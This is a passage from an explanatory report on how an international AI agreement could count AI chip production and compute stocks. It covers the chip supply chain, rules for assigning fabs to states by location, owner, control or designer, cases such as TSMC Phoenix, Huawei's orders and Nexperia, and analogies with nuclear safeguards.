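# Verifying domestic chip production and compute capacity under an international AI agreement

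## How AI chips are made and what an agreement would need to count

Several groups of researchers have proposed that governments limit the development of advanced AI by treaty, and each party to such a treaty would need a way to check on the others. Most of the proposals start with hardware. Developers train large AI models on thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for training or running such models. These chips are costly physical objects that only a handful of firms know how to make. A party that knew how many AI chips another state makes and holds could calculate an upper limit on how much training that state can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. This includes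 counting chips and finding out what they are computing.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is a convenient chip to follow because analysts use it as a unit of computing capacity. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, and analysts use this unit to add up chips of different makes and generations. Nvidia designs the H100's circuits, orders the finished chips and sells them. It is "fabless", meaning it owns no fab (a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers). AMD, Google and Amazon also design AI chips and have other companies make them. In China, the leading designers are Huawei and Cambricon.

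Foundries are firms that make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry for the H100. It starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across, and builds the circuits on it layer by layer over roughly three months. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the surface or deposit new material where the pattern allows. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use it. A saw then cuts the finished wafer into dies, the individual pieces of patterned silicon. The H100's die is unusually large, at 814 square millimetres, so a wafer fits only about sixty. Defects spoil some of them, and the share that work is called the yield. Samsung and Intel run the other advanced foundries outside China. In China, SMIC makes most of Huawei's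 AI chips with older lithography machines, because export controls keep extreme-ultraviolet machines out of the country.

A logic die, which does the calculating, sits idle unless data reach it quickly, so AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Other plants make this memory by stacking eight or more memory dies and wiring them together vertically. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it, and CXMT is the main Chinese firm trying to catch up. In the next step, called advanced packaging, a plant mounts the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin base so that they work as one chip. An H100 has one logic die and five working stacks, and Nvidia's later B200 has two logic dies and eight stacks. TSMC also does most of this packaging, with some help from ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States.

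Packaging is the first step at which AI chips can be counted, because it turns separate parts into a working chip that its maker can test and number. Some of the parts made before this step will go into other products or be scrapped.

Assemblers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Supermicro then build the chips into servers, typically eight H100s to a machine, and the buyers install the servers in data centres. The largest buyers are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, but there are many smaller ones, and they resell, rent out and move their machines. Each step offers something different to enter in a ledger:

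| Step | Main firms | What one could count |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei, Cambricon | Chips ordered and sold |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | Wafers started and finished |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron, CXMT | HBM stacks |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Working AI chips |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Supermicro | Servers, and the chips in each |
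| Data centre | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and many others | Installed chips |

A single H100 can be designed in California, use silicon made in Taiwan and memory made in Korea, and go into a server built in Mexico. The parties therefore need to define "domestic production" by agreeing which step counts, and whether a foreign-owned fab belongs to the host state (where it stands) or the owner state (where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters).

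### Capacity, output and stock

People discussing chip production often confuse capacity, output and stock. Capacity is how much a plant could make. Foundries usually state it in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers a plant can begin processing in a month. Output is how much the plant made over a given period. Stock is the number of chips that exist on a given date, regardless of who made them or when.

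The three can lie far apart. Take an imaginary fab with a capacity of 10,000 wafer starts per month, or 120,000 a year. If orders fill 80 percent of it, the fab starts 96,000 wafers. If 30 percent of those carry AI chips and the rest carry phone processors, the AI wafers come to 28,800, which is 24 percent of the capacity figure. An outsider who knows only the capacity will overstate the fab's AI output about fourfold. The same gap should also worry an inspector who knows the output exactly, since the owner could quadruple it without building anything, simply by filling the plant and turning the phone customers away. (HBM and packaging would have to keep up, which is one reason to watch them too.)

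Stopping production does not immediately reduce a state's stock of AI chips, because the chips keep working for years. A state with 3 million H100-equivalents would still have 3 million the day after closing every fab.

The "computing capacity" or "installed capacity" of a data centre is the computing power of the chips there, so it is a stock. It is easily confused with the capacity of a fab, which is a different quantity.

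### What different clauses would require

An agreement might cap production over a period, for example at 500,000 H100-equivalents a year. To check compliance, the parties need to know what passed through the plants in that year. Capacity figures are enough on their own only if the country's fabs could not reach the cap even at full output. A production cap does not limit the chips a state already has. A state with 3 million H100-equivalents could add 500,000 every year and hold 5 million after four years, less any it had retired, and it could import more unless another clause prevented it.

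A cap on installed capacity deals with this by limiting the stock of chips, which determines how much training a state can do. It is also much harder to check. Production records that begin when the treaty enters into force omit chips made earlier, so the parties need an opening inventory, followed by records of output, imports, exports and retirements. An error in the opening inventory makes later totals wrong for as long as those chips keep running.

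The mildest clause is a duty to report, which sets no ceiling and can cover capacity, output or stock. The United States had a national version under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which called for companies to report the location and total computing power of any computing cluster above $10^{20}$ operations per second. That threshold is roughly 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit precision common in training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In an international version, the state would report through a formal declaration to the other parties or to an inspectorate. Neither kind of cap works without declared figures to test, so reporting is a plausible place for negotiators to begin.

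### Why chips come before data centres

Most of the proposals put chips first, although large data centres are easier to see because they draw a great deal of power and show up in satellite pictures. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give four reasons for starting with chips. Advances in distributed training, in which separate sites train one model together, will let many data centres act as one. Covert data centres may be hard to detect. Chips are closer than buildings to the activity that the treaty would regulate. The chip supply chain is also narrow enough to monitor. They propose locating the chips, either through declarations and inspections or at the fabrication plants, and then keeping them under observation.

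The first of these reasons is the strongest argument against a method based on data centres alone. If sites of 5,000 chips can combine for a large training run, as Scher and Thiergart think possible, inspectors cannot safely ignore sites of that size, which are much harder to spot than sites of 100,000. Inspectors still need to monitor data centres, because the chips end up there and eventually have to be counted there. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, and expect chip monitoring to be more reliable.

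The narrow supply chain now helps verification less than it once did. When China bought its AI chips mainly from Nvidia, American sales records gave outsiders a rough idea of the Chinese stock, apart from smuggled chips. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites TrendForce, a Taipei research firm, which expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls to 21 percent from 34 percent a year earlier. The number of Chinese plants that matter is still small, but outsiders increasingly need China's consent to see what those plants make.

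The literature on such schemes is young. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker drew on nuclear treaties and concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on chip-intensive AI would be no worse than those already managed in arms control. Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), compared ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, from satellite images to mechanisms built into chips. Scher and Thiergart made locating AI hardware the first of three goals and judged verification feasible given substantial political will, although most of their mechanisms would first need years of research. Harack and colleagues at Oxford, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), tested several possible agreements against deliberately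 pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), described six largely independent layers of checks, some inside the chips, some attached to them and some reliant on people, such as whistleblower programmes.

The most far-reaching proposal is MIRI's draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out its text, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. The treaty would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) and require approval for runs above $10^{22}$. It would also cap unmonitored stock by forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents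 (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside a monitored facility.

Those numbers give an idea of how exact a chip count would have to be. The time $t$ that $N$ chips need for a training run of $C$ operations is

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times p \times u}$$

where $p$ is the peak speed of one chip and $u$ the share of that speed which the run achieves in practice. An H100 manages about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and 40 percent is a reasonable guess for $u$. Sixteen H100s would then need about five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations, which makes the limit of 16 look sensible, although the same chips would pass the approval threshold of $10^{22}$ in eighteen days. Ten thousand hidden H100s would reach $10^{24}$ in three days. For a state with a million H100-equivalents, 10,000 is one percent of the stock. Under a ceiling this low, then, a national count accurate to within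 one percent could still miss enough hardware for a serious violation. A treaty with a higher ceiling could live with a rougher count.

### The diplomatic situation in December 2026

The US and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about counting chips. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Export controls, the subject closest to a chip count, hardly came up. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his side had taken national-security controls "off the table", according to The Korea Times. The incident channel was still not operational in mid-November, VOA (2026) reported.

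Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", and Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

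The two governments moved no closer on chips. Beijing's readout did not mention chip controls, and a new US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the meeting, as *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) pointed out. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. Its four points concern the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risk, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In early December Trump and Xi were days away from a fourth meeting this year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

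Neither government seems likely to propose a chip count now. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China would show Washington how well the export controls are working each time it declared its output. Former Biden administration officials have said that at talks in Geneva in May 2024, their Chinese counterparts tied progress on AI safety to the removal of those controls, though Greer said the subject did not arise in the AI talks this September.

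The United States has gone further with its partners, signing the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on technology supply chains that dates from December 2025. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, puts its membership at 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and notes the criticism that it is non-binding. In the declaration's full text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories undertake to safeguard "sensitive technologies", which include components and the means of producing them, and so presumably AI chips and fabs. They also resolve to set up working groups, and one of the five proposed groups would deal with supply chains. That group could in principle collect production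 figures, but the declaration does not require signatories to count or report chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands and China did not sign it, so a production count would lack TSMC, ASML and SMIC.

None of these texts obliges a state to account for its AI chips, and neither do the older export-control regimes. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, for instance, some forty states exchange information about certain exports of sensitive goods and about licences they have refused, but they do not report what they make or hold at home. The arrangement is not legally binding, and China is not a member. A treaty duty to declare chip production or stocks would very probably be the first of its kind.

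## Deciding whether a fab counts by location, owner or customer

TSMC, which is headquartered in Hsinchu, Taiwan, runs a large fab in Phoenix, Arizona, whose customers include Nvidia, a California company. If an agreement capped each party's production, American and Taiwanese negotiators could each argue that the Phoenix wafers counted toward the other's cap. If two states follow different counting rules, some fabs will appear in both totals and others in neither.

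### Four ways to assign a fab

The simplest rule is to count a fab's output towards the state where it is located, whoever owns it. Market researchers often count this way. Semiconductor Digest reported that the research firm IC Insights counted Samsung's American capacity as North American, not South Korean. A location rule suits a production cap or a reporting duty because the host state licenses the plant and can open it to inspectors, but it is a poor guide to who will receive the chips.

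The parties could instead assign a fab's output to the owner state, where its ultimate parent company is based. An owner count shows how much manufacturing a state's companies run worldwide, which matters if the parties fear that a state will evade its cap by having those companies build abroad. But it can badly overstate the output a government could use in a crisis. The American memory maker Micron, for example, owns large fabs in Singapore and Taiwan, but the US government has no authority over their sites, power supply or most of their staff.

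Effective control is harder to determine. A state has it if its companies or authorities can decide in practice what a fab makes and whether it runs. Parties worried about breakout, a sudden dash to produce more than the agreement allows, need to know who has effective control more than who owns the shares. But control is often shared by the operator's engineers, the host's police and courts, and a foreign government that licenses the spare parts. Outsiders may not learn which of them prevails until they disagree.

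The parties could also count chips toward the total of the designer's home state. A foundry delivers chips to the designer that ordered them, so the designer's nationality is the best early clue to who will sell the chips and to whom. But Nvidia sells all over the world, so counting every Nvidia chip toward a cap on the United States would treat exports as American capacity. The rule also fails when a customer lies about whose design it is ordering.

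The choice makes an enormous difference to the totals. Yole Group's *Semiconductor Foundry Landscape to Transform by 2030* (2025) gives shares of world capacity and wafer demand that come close to three of the four rules:

| | Capacity on its territory | Capacity its companies own | Wafers its companies order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 20% | 57% |
| Mainland China | 21% | 15% | 5% |

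Counted by location, China has twice as much capacity as the United States. Counted by owner, it has three quarters as much, and counted by customer, the United States has more than eleven times as much as China. Southeast Asia, mainly Singapore and Malaysia, hosts another 6 percent of world capacity, but its companies own practically none of it. Yole's "foundry capacity" charts in *The $500 billion fab race* (Cambou, 2025) cover companies that make their own designs as well as contract foundries, so the percentages describe the whole chip industry. The split for AI chips could look quite different.

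A little notation shows why everyone has to use the same rule. Let $Q_{ij}$ be the output of fabs that stand in state $i$ and belong to companies from state $j$. State $i$'s total is then

$$L_i = \sum_j Q_{ij} \quad \text{by location, and} \quad O_i = \sum_j Q_{ji} \quad \text{by ownership.}$$

Let $L_i$ be the output of fabs located in state $i$, and $O_i$ the output of fabs owned by its companies. The gap $L_i - O_i$ equals what foreign companies make in state $i$ minus what its own companies make abroad. Summed over all states, $L_i$ and $O_i$ give the same world total, because each measure counts every fab once. If states use different rules, the total can count a fab twice or miss it. Suppose a Taiwanese-owned fab in the United States makes 20,000 wafers a month. If the United States reports by location and Taiwan by ownership, both count the fab, which adds 40,000 wafers a month to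 the world total. If the United States reports by ownership and Taiwan by location, neither counts it.

### China: most production was foreign in 2021

IC Insights' *China-Based IC Production to Represent 21.2% of China IC Market in 2026* (2022) put the Chinese chip market at $186.5 billion in 2021, roughly the value of the chips that electronics makers in China used. Fabs in China made $31.2 billion of chips, or 16.7 percent of that. Companies headquartered in China made only $12.3 billion, which was 39.4 percent of production and 6.6 percent of the market. The other $18.9 billion came from the Chinese plants of TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, Intel, UMC and other foreign firms. Counting by location would thus have credited China with two and a half times as much production as counting only Chinese companies. In 2020, Chinese companies had a slightly smaller share of production, 36.5 percent of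 $22.7 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest (2021).

The $12.3 billion is not quite a full owner count either, since it leaves out whatever Chinese-owned companies made abroad.

A bigger problem is that these figures are in dollars. The foundry is paid for making the chip, and the designer sells it for far more if it is an AI chip. If a wafer costs the designer $16,000 and carries 50 good dies, each die costs $320. If the designer then sells the finished chips for $25,000 each, the wafer brings in $1.25 million. These round numbers are roughly those for an H100. Memory and packaging account for some of the difference, but most of it goes to the designer. Production statistics based on foundry prices would record only $16,000 of output for the host state.

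Companies that make and sell their own designs, such as Samsung and SK Hynix, book the full selling price, while foundries book only what they charge for manufacturing. Sales figures therefore understate Chinese companies' share of chip production in China. Of the $12.3 billion from Chinese companies in 2021, IC Insights attributed $9.6 billion to foundries such as SMIC and only $2.7 billion to companies selling their own chips. If the foundries' customers resold those chips at twice the foundry price, counting the resale value would raise the Chinese companies' total to $21.9 billion and their share of production from 39 to about 54 percent, with no change in the number of wafers made. That somewhat overstates the correction, because TSMC's and UMC's output in China would need the same markup. IC Insights adjusted for the problem in its forecast for 2026, which put production in China at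 8.1 percent of the world chip market, or about 10 percent after marking up the foundries' sales.

The forecast was too high, at least on the evidence so far. IC Insights expected $58.2 billion of production in China in 2026. TechInsights, which now publishes the same series, expected only $33.6 billion for 2025, or 18.4 percent of the $183.0 billion market, in its *McClean Report November 2025* (2025). The public summary gives only a combined figure for domestic and foreign companies.

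The available data suggests that Chinese companies' share has risen well above its 2021 level of 39.4 percent. At that share, they would have made $13.2 billion of the $33.6 billion. But Yole put the revenue of China's foundry industry alone, without Chinese memory makers, at $16.4 billion, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *Semiconductor industry 2025* (2025). Dividing $16.4 billion by $33.6 billion would not give a reliable new share, because research firms draw their boundaries differently.

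Yole's capacity figures, the newest public split by owner, also point to a falling foreign share of China's chip industry. If China hosts 21 percent of world capacity and Chinese companies' fabs in China account for 15 percent, foreign companies own the remaining 6 percent, or about 29 percent of China's capacity. In the mid-2010s, foreign companies controlled the vast majority of China's capacity for 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size, according to Evertiq's *Korean and Taiwanese companies control 56% of 300mm fab capacity*. These numbers don't form a single series, since IC Insights' 61 percent foreign share in 2021 measures sales and Yole's 29 percent measures wafer capacity, but it is hard to doubt that the foreign share has fallen.

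For AI chips, counting China's fabs by location and counting them by owner probably give much closer results than any of these figures imply. The large foreign plants there make flash memory, ordinary working memory and older kinds of logic, while SMIC makes most of Huawei's AI dies. If an agreement covered only AI chips, ownership in China would matter mainly for memory and for what the foreign plants could make if their owners lost them.

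### The United States: most capacity was abroad in 2022

American companies own far more chipmaking capacity than is located in the United States. At the end of 2022 they had capacity for 4.6 million wafers a month, 2.0 million at home and 2.6 million abroad, according to Knometa Research figures reported by Clarke in *More than half US-owned chipmaking capacity is overseas*. (Knometa converts all wafers to 200-millimetre equivalents; a 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area.) Singapore had 22 percent of the American-owned total, Taiwan 12 percent and Japan 10 percent. The Americas was the only major chipmaking region whose companies had more capacity abroad than at home.

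Micron held 65 percent of the overseas capacity, or about 1.7 million wafers a month, so the American "surplus" abroad was mostly memory. This capacity would matter for an agreement that limits high-bandwidth memory, but an inspector could not add it to a count of AI logic dies.

Another 14 percent of the overseas capacity, some 360,000 wafers a month, belonged to GlobalFoundries, headquartered in New York State. At the time, Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment fund, held more than 80 percent of GlobalFoundries' shares. Counting by ultimate parent would therefore have assigned that capacity, and the company's American fabs, to the United Arab Emirates. Knometa stopped at the operating company and counted the capacity as American. An agreement that counts fabs by owner has to specify how far up the ownership chain to look and whether a government investment fund counts as a parent.

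Knometa's figures also omit foreign-owned fabs in the United States, which a count by location has to include. Samsung has made chips in Austin, Texas, since the 1990s. TSMC began volume production in Phoenix in late 2024, and in October 2025 the company and Nvidia presented the first wafer made there of Blackwell chips, the generation of AI chips that followed the H100. In mid-2025, Cambou listed TSMC's $165 billion plan for Arizona, with three new fabs and two advanced packaging plants, and Samsung's delayed $37 billion plan for two fabs in Taylor, Texas.

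The OECD's *The chip landscape* counts fabs by location. It puts advanced logic capacity, in 200-millimetre equivalents, at 0.84 million wafers a month in the United States, 1.55 million in Taiwan and 0.39 million in China. The United States has another 0.62 million planned or under construction, and a good part of that will be Taiwanese- or Korean-owned.

The first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Under a location rule, its dies count as American and the finished chips as Taiwanese. The rule avoids double counting only if the parties apply it separately to each step, with one ledger for dies and another for finished chips.

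### Cases that pull the rules apart

The foreign fabs in China and the United States give different answers under different rules, and so do some plants elsewhere:

| Case | Location | Ultimate parent | Who runs it | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | China | South Korea | Samsung | Samsung |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | China | South Korea | SK Hynix | SK Hynix |
| TSMC, Nanjing | China | Taiwan | TSMC | Varies by order |
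| TSMC, Phoenix | United States | Taiwan | TSMC | Mostly American |
| ESMC, Dresden | Germany | Taiwan (70%) | TSMC | Varies by order |
| TSMC dies that reached Huawei | Taiwan | Taiwan | TSMC | Huawei, behind another name |

Samsung's Xi'an plant makes 40 percent of the company's flash memory, and SK Hynix's Wuxi plant makes 40 percent of its DRAM, the working memory of computers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*. Flash stores data and is not part of an AI chip, so Xi'an would not enter a count of AI chips under any rule. Wuxi comes closer to being counted because makers of high-bandwidth memory stack DRAM dies, but the plant runs only conventional processes. If the agreement covered DRAM suitable for stacking, inspectors would have to establish which of Wuxi's dies qualify, and the location rule would make China responsible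 for declaring them.

The "who runs it" column leaves out the United States, which also has some control over these fabs. Both Korean companies depend heavily on American etching machines in China. Until the end of 2025, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC could bring American tools into their Chinese fabs under standing exemptions. Washington then gave the two Korean companies licences for one year at a time, as Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* (2025) reported. In November 2026 it was withholding approval for tools that SK Hynix needed at Dalian, its other Chinese memory site, according to *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026). SK Hynix owns the plant and China hosts it, but the United States can limit its growth. An effective-control rule would have to divide control among the three, and there is no obvious way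 to do that.

When a country's total capacity is small, one foreign-owned plant can make up a sizeable share of it. TSMC planned the first phase of its Nanjing fab for 20,000 300-millimetre wafers a month on a 16-nanometre process. That equals 45,000 of the smaller wafers the OECD uses to measure capacity, or about 12 percent of the advanced logic capacity it finds in China. The process is old but still relevant, because Nvidia's V100, its main training chip of 2017, used a refined version of it.

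Joint ventures need a further rule. TSMC owns 70 percent of ESMC, which is building a fab in Dresden for 40,000 wafers a month, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10 percent each. The parties to the agreement could assign the whole output to Taiwan, as the home of the majority owner. They could divide it by shareholding, giving Taiwan 28,000 wafers, Germany 8,000 and the Netherlands 4,000. They could also divide it by who takes the wafers. IC Insights did something similar in its old 300-millimetre figures, crediting Micron with the capacity it drew from Inotera, its joint venture with Nanya of Taiwan. Any of these methods can give consistent counts, but only if all the parties use the same one.

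Majority-ownership tests look weak when state funds hold shares in a fab. In 2020 SMIC told its shareholders that its stake in the Shanghai subsidiary running its most advanced lines would fall to about 38.5 percent, with Chinese state-backed funds holding the rest. SMIC still accounted for the subsidiary as one it controls. Under a rule that required a parent to hold more than half the shares, the most important AI chip fab in China would have had no parent. Using SMIC's place of incorporation would not have helped, because SMIC is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Every plausible owner was Chinese, so the error would not have affected the national total, but it would have changed which company an inspector asked for the records.

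### The dies that reached Huawei

Huawei's orders at TSMC are the clearest example of how a rule that relies on the customer's name can fail. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American export controls. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that Huawei still obtained thousands of advanced wafers through Chinese chip design firms, including Bitmain and its affiliate Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later cited government officials who put the total at more than two million dies. A wafer holds fewer than a hundred of these dies, so two million would have taken more than 20,000 wafers. The two accounts differ considerably, and TSMC has not published a count.

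Counting by location or by owner correctly classifies all of these dies as Taiwanese, but a Taiwanese production figure would not have shown that they ended up in China's stock of AI chips. Counting by designer would have given the right country, but only because the company named on the order happened to be Chinese. If a front company in Singapore had placed the order, the designer rule would have given the wrong country.

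American regulators have since written a designer rule into law and have had to amend it repeatedly. Foundries and packaging firms must presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer is a controlled AI chip, unless they can show otherwise. One way to do so was to have an approved packaging firm confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. (An H100 has 80 billion.) The version that took effect on 19 November 2026 removes that option for designers from China and several other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and for companies whose ultimate parents have their headquarters there. In South Korea's Electronic Times, 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains the worry that Chinese investors could set up front companies in Southeast Asia, split a design into pieces below the transistor limit, and have Korean or Taiwanese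 foundries make them.

Under this fix, designers headquartered outside Taiwan and a list of favoured countries cannot become "authorized", whoever owns them, and Israeli firms are among those shut out, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An export authority can accept excluding some honest customers because its aim is to stop shipments. A treaty inspectorate needs an accurate count, and excluding those customers does not help it get one. It would do better to require foundries to keep the design files and delivery records of every large logic die, so that inspectors can compare suspicious orders with chips found elsewhere.

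### Nexperia, where owner, host and operator separated

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, not AI chips, but it is the best recent test of the rules because in 2025 its owner, managers and Chinese plants stopped cooperating. The company is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, and packages many of its chips in Dongguan, China. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020.

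In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act over Nexperia, citing poor governance and risks to European supply, and suspended the order in November. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that an Amsterdam court meanwhile suspended Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a Nexperia director and put nearly all the voting rights on Wingtech's shares under independent administration. Beijing temporarily banned exports of the chips packaged in Dongguan, and carmakers ran short of them. Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* describes the company as still "fractured along national lines".

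Nexperia's Chinese plants stopped following orders from its headquarters in Nijmegen in October 2025. Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and of opening unauthorised bank accounts. The plants have since been qualifying Chinese wafer suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims from the Chinese proceedings, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

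If a chip agreement had been in force, an ownership rule would have required China to declare the output of the Hamburg and Manchester plants, because Wingtech owned the shares. But Wingtech could not have supplied the figures. Its auditor was unable to verify 57 percent of Wingtech's assets, most of them in Nexperia entities that Wingtech could not enter. A control rule would have assigned the European plants to the Netherlands and the Dongguan plant to China, but only after someone had established whose instructions each plant was following, and two courts disagreed about who had the right to give those instructions. Under a location rule, Germany, Britain and China would each have declared the plants on their own soil throughout the dispute.

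Nexperia's ownership may soon change again. Court-appointed officials are gauging investors' interest in a majority or minority stake and deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese operations and only a minority share of the rest (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*). If fabs are counted by owner, either change could shift reported production between states mid-year even though no equipment moved.

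### Could a host state run a seized fab?

The location rule can overstate a host country's breakout capacity because it counts foreign-owned fabs whether or not the host could use them against the owner's wishes. If seized fabs soon stop working, foreign-owned capacity is less dangerous than the same amount of domestically owned capacity.

TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, argued in 2022 that nobody could take over his company by force, because its fabs depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis made a similar claim about China's own fabs, which they said would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months" if the United States cut off servicing and every tool with any American content. Both had a reason to stress this dependence, because Liu wanted to deter an invasion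 and the SemiAnalysis team was arguing for tighter controls.

Some plants in China have kept running after losing foreign support. Yangtze Memory, a Chinese flash maker, has continued to produce and expand since American toolmakers withdrew their engineers in October 2022, but it had its own experienced staff and could still buy from other countries. Nexperia's Chinese plants also still operate without the company's headquarters in Nijmegen, but they package simple chips, which is far easier than making AI dies. If a fab in Wuxi or Nanjing were seized, most of the local staff would probably stay, but process recipes, software support and replacement parts would become harder to get over time.

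Even a fab that fails in six months can do damage first. If a seized plant starts at 20,000 wafers a month and its output falls in a straight line to zero over six months, it makes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 20{,}000 \times 6 = 60{,}000 \text{ wafers}$$

before it stops. The product mix limits how useful those would be. A flash plant such as Xi'an cannot switch to logic dies in that time, and a logic fab needs a finished design for the process it runs, plus the usual three months or so of processing. The inspectorate could reasonably count foreign-owned fabs at full capacity in the host's production declaration and discount them in a separate estimate of breakout. It should also treat any change of operator as a reason to inspect at once.

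### How nuclear safeguards and national accounts deal with it

The same question arose for nuclear treaties in the 1960s, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty starts with location. Each member state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on nuclear material in all peaceful activities within its territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere". "Territory" covers a plant on a state's soil, whoever owns it. "Jurisdiction" and "control" extend the duty to activities abroad for which the state is responsible, so it cannot avoid safeguards by building a plant in another country.

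Ownership matters little in nuclear safeguards. The British and Dutch governments and two German utilities own the uranium enrichment company Urenco, but inspectors account for the uranium at its plant in Almelo as material in the Netherlands. When material crosses a border, safeguards agreements specify when responsibility for it passes from one state to the other. A chip treaty could work the same way, with the host state declaring the fab and the parties specifying when a shipped die or chip moves from one state's account to another's.

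The nuclear wording would need tightening for chips. In safeguards, "control" refers to a state's responsibility for an activity, and a state is not responsible merely because a private company has its headquarters there. If a chip treaty copied the phrase without this clarification, Taiwan might have to declare the Phoenix and Nanjing fabs while the United States and China declared them too. One solution is to count only the host's entry towards a total and have the owner state file a matching report for checking. The two reports would come from different governments, so inspectors could start by investigating any discrepancy between them.

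Classifying fabs by territory is also awkward for Taiwan, where most AI dies are made. China claims Taiwan, and a treaty that listed TSMC's fabs under either name would reopen that dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear safeguards, has dealt with this problem for half a century. Taiwan is not a member of the agency, but the IAEA inspects nuclear material there under older agreements, including a three-way arrangement with the United States. A chip inspectorate would probably need a similar side agreement.

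National accounts, the statistics behind gross domestic product (GDP), use a residence principle, which assigns each company unit to the economy where its main economic interest lies. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary is therefore resident in the United States and its production enters American GDP, while profits that belong to the parent count as income for Taiwan. A chip declaration should likewise record location and ownership separately. But national accounts track legal units and money, which can move between countries without any factory moving. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies shifted intellectual property there. A treaty can avoid this distortion by counting wafers and chips at the physical plant.

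### Where ownership records fail

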